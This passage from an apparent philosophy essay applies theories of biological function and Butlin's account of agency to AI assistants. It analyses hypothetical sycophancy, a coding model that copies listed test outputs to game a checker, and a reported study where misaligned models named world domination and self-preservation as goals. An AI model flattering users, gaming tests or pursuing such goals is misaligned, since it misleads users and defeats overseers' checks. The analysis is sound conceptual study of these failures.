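- A user says that a diet cures migraine, and the assistant agrees.
- A newspaper uses the assistant to summarise readers' letters. In training, every opinion in a prompt belonged to the person who would read the answer, but these opinions belong to strangers. The agreement part responds to them anyway, so the summaries side with the letters.
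- The company also trains the assistant to write programs. An automatic checker runs each program on three inputs, which the prompt lists along with their correct outputs. Training strengthens a part that copies these outputs into the program, which then gets full marks but fails on any other input.

| View of function | Agrees with a false claim | Summarises the letters | Copies the listed outputs |
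|---|---|---|---|
| Most proximal effect | Working: the prompt stated an opinion and the part favoured agreement | Mismatched: the part responds as usual, but no reader is pleased | Working: it copies outputs when the prompt lists them |
| Training objective | Working: raters gave such answers high scores | No verdict: training never scored answers like these | Working: the program gets full marks |
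| What made outputs succeed | Working: the user holds the opinion, as the approving raters did | Mismatched: the reader doesn't hold the opinion | Working: the checker runs only the listed inputs |
| Designers' and users' purposes | Malfunctioning: people use the assistant to get accurate answers | Malfunctioning: the newspaper wants neutral summaries | Malfunctioning: the company wants programs that handle any input |

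The verdicts based on designers' and users' purposes apply to the whole assistant, and the others apply to the part. On the deployment view, a part that doesn't serve people's purposes has no function, so it can't malfunction. "Malfunctioning" is also a strong word for an assistant that answers accurately whenever nobody has stated an opinion.

If the raters had checked every claim, the part's signal in the migraine case would be false on Millikan's approach, but the part would not be malfunctioning. Millikan, whom Fagerberg and Garson quote, distinguishes malfunctioning from failing to perform a function, because many healthy parts can perform their functions only in suitable surroundings.

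Fagerberg and Garson don't accept that a healthy part can fail to perform its function. So two views call the part that responds to the letters mismatched but mean different things by it. On the proximal view, the part does its whole job and only the usual benefit is missing. On Millikan's approach, the part fails to do its job because the reader doesn't hold the opinion, although nothing in it is broken.

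The training-objective view doesn't settle the case of the letters. The company could use the reward model to score a summary, but the reward model learned from people's ratings of answers to their own prompts, so its score might be only a guess. Bergman discusses a similar gap, which he takes from Martínez. Suppose a speck flies past too fast for any frog's tongue to catch. No frog ever caught such a speck, and many rules fit all the past successes but differ on this case. Similarly, training would have rewarded agreeing with the opinions in the prompt exactly as much as agreeing with the reader's, because in training they were the same opinions.

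When the assistant flatters a user or copies the listed outputs, all three views based on selection imply that the part is working. A pluralist can therefore accept all three without saying that the part is both working and failing. The view based on people's purposes disagrees, but it answers a different question, whether the assistant does what people want, rather than describing the same history in another way. So in these two cases, the harm comes from the gap between what training selected for and what people want, and little of it comes from the indeterminacy that Goode and Griffiths had in mind.

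This gap affects how to repair the assistant. If a hardware fault corrupted some of the weights, the company could restore the copy it saved at the end of training. That wouldn't fix the flattery or the copied outputs, because the saved copy contains the same parts. To fix those, the company has to check more of the rated answers, or hide the correct outputs, and train again. This is a good reason to say that the fault is in the training, specifically in the scoring. But if the company promises a refund for malfunctions, it shouldn't refuse one to a customer with a useless program because a part inside the assistant is working perfectly.

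### When a system has a goal

What a model is for doesn't by itself show what it wants, though people often infer one from the other, as when they say that a flattering assistant is trying to please them. A heart is for pumping, but it isn't trying to do anything. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, asks what kind of history gives a whole system a goal.

Butlin starts from Dretske's theory of action. On this theory, a system acts if it has learned to produce some behaviour when it is in a certain inner state, and learned this partly because the state correlates with some feature of its surroundings. A bird that learns to peck at red pellets meets this condition. So does AlexNet, a 2012 network that sorts pictures into 1,000 categories, because it learned to answer "panda" when in a state that correlates with pictures of pandas. Butlin thinks AlexNet has a function but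 no goal, so he looks for a stricter condition.

AlexNet learned by supervised learning. Its training procedure supplied the correct label after each picture, and its answers did not affect which picture came next. In reinforcement learning, a system receives only a reward, and its outputs help determine its next input. Butlin's example is a network that learned to play Atari games from the screen and the score. In such a game, a move that earns no points may be the only way to reach a position where points are available.

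The network used a method called Q-learning, which keeps an estimate, Q, of the total reward that will follow from each action in each state. After each action, it moves that estimate part of the way towards a better one. The size of the error is

error = R + γ × Q(next state, best action there) − Q(this state, this action)

R is the reward just received, and γ makes later rewards count for less, as before.

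Suppose that an assistant gets a vague question. It can answer at once, which it has learned is worth 4, or it can ask what the user means. Asking earns nothing, but it makes possible a better answer that earns 10. Let γ be 0.9, start the other two estimates at 0, and correct half of the error each time. If the assistant tries asking in three conversations, the estimates change like this:

| Conversation | Estimate for asking | Estimate for the better answer |
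|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 5 |
| 2 | 2.25 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 8.75 |

After the third conversation, the estimate for asking is higher than the 4 for answering at once. Asking has never earned any reward, so the assistant is learning to ask because of what asking leads to. If this continues, the two estimates approach 9 and 10.

On Butlin's account, a feature of a network has a function if training preserved it for its effects. The whole system has a goal only if it learned to produce outputs because they helped it do well over a series of interactions. Butlin calls this sensitivity to instrumental value, and he thinks AlexNet's training lacked it.

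An engineer could use supervised learning to train a second network to copy every move of the Atari player. Butlin denies that the copy would be an agent, because the usefulness of the moves would have affected only its training examples and not how it learned from them. He thinks the original player is still an agent after its training ends, since its moves still result from the right kind of history. These verdicts depend on history, as functions do on the selected-effects theory. So we can't tell how something will behave from whether it is an agent in Butlin's sense, because the player and its copy would make the same moves.

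By this standard, a language model that has only been pretrained is not an agent, because its guesses never affected which word came next in the training text. It might learn to consider which words could come later, but only to predict the next one. Fine-tuning with a reward is different, because each word the model writes becomes part of its input and the reward depends on the whole answer. The model can therefore learn to write an opening because of the ending it allows. *Do Language Agents Have Wellbeing?*, a set of lecture slides, reports that Butlin accepts in a later paper that such chatbots are agents, with the reservation that their training usually rewards the reply to a single prompt and not a whole conversation.

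### "The model is trying to"

On the proximal view, the agreement part is for making agreement likely. We can't infer from this what the model is trying to do, because the part is not the whole model. For that, we would also need to know that the whole assistant learned to agree because of what agreement led to.

The training-objective view comes closer, because predicting tokens and earning high scores can be functions of a whole network. By Butlin's standard, a fine-tuned model is, in a minimal sense, trying to write answers that score well, but a pretrained model is not trying to predict the next token. The purposes we can attribute to the fine-tuned model this way don't extend beyond what training scored. If the company scored each reply separately, the assistant's training history gives us no reason to say that it is trying to make the user come back tomorrow, even if flattery has that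 effect. We would have such a reason if the company had rewarded return visits.

Millikan's approach suggests that the assistant is trying to tell users what they want to hear. If so, what it says must depend on what they want. For example, it should stop agreeing with a user who states an opinion and asks for the strongest objections to it. If the part still favours agreement, the description explains why raters rewarded the part but not what the assistant is trying to do.

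On the deployment view, the assistant is *supposed* to be accurate, and perhaps the company is trying to inform people through it. To say that the assistant itself is trying to be accurate, we would need evidence that accuracy influences its choice of words. Rewards for accurate answers could produce such an influence if the model can learn to tell which answers are accurate.

Butlin's minimal sense, even where it applies, is weaker than what people usually mean by "trying". He says his account isn't meant to describe what it is for a person to have a goal in mind. In *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, Butlin (2023) describes a stronger form of agency, and thinks that a system that uses a model of its surroundings to look ahead may reasonably count as acting for reasons. *Agency from a causal perspective* likewise treats doing things for reasons as the most important feature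 of goal-directed agents, ahead of having choices and affecting the world. An assistant might predict that a correction would annoy the user, compare this with the likely result of agreeing, and agree for that reason. The agreement part simply responds to a stated opinion, without predicting or comparing outcomes.

Wanting something may require even more. *Do Language Agents Have Wellbeing?* describes the philosopher Warren Quinn's example of Radioman, who is in a state that makes him turn on radios although he sees no value in it. Butlin uses the case to argue that a state can steer behaviour towards a goal without being a desire. Software built around a language model can store a list of goals in plain English and include it in every prompt, but on his account this shows only that the system represents its goals. To have desires, it would also need to reason about how to achieve its goals,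 and to acquire and revise them in ways that make them fit together. Whether language models learned this kind of reasoning as a means of predicting text is an open empirical question.

### Inputs unlike the training data

No description of a part's function is enough to predict what the part will do in new conditions. A part's function depends on its past, but its behaviour depends on its present weights, and parts with different weights can have the same function. Suppose the agreement part in one assistant responds to phrases such as "I'm sure that", while the agreement part in another responds to a confident tone. Both grew because they detected the raters' opinions in training, and they did so equally well. When a letter to the newspaper begins "The council has plainly lost its mind", only the second part responds.

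A defender of the proximal view could describe each part's response more narrowly, so that the two parts have different functions. We could then predict the difference from those functions, but only because someone had already examined what each part responds to. Knowing what training selected for would still help us decide which responses count as mistakes.

Knowing a system's goal in Butlin's sense doesn't let us predict its behaviour in new situations either. The corner-seeking mouse learned its moves because they led to rewards, so by his standard it is an agent whose goal is reward. But it runs to the corner even when the cheese is somewhere else.

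Sometimes a model's behaviour is even further from anything its training was for. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) reports answers from models that became broadly misaligned, some of them trained on trivia and others on code. When asked what goal they would pursue if no one controlled them, the trivia models gave answers that included world domination and self-preservation. No plausible account of what training on trivia selected for includes world domination. The answers are weak evidence about what the models would actually do, since such questions invite dramatic replies, but they show that a model can respond in ways nobody would predict from its function.

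Researchers have to test a model to find out what goals it has now. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) examined how fully models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic use their abilities to pursue a goal they are given. Goal-directedness was fairly consistent across tasks and distinct from performance, and most of the models were not fully goal-directed.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) notes that there is no established method for reliably attributing goals to such systems. It tests a language-model agent that moves through a grid towards a target. The agent's performance varied with the difficulty of the task, but held up when the researchers changed the grid without changing its difficulty. To test the agreement part in this way, one would rewrite a letter to express the same opinion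 in a hesitant tone, then check whether the summary still takes the letter's side.
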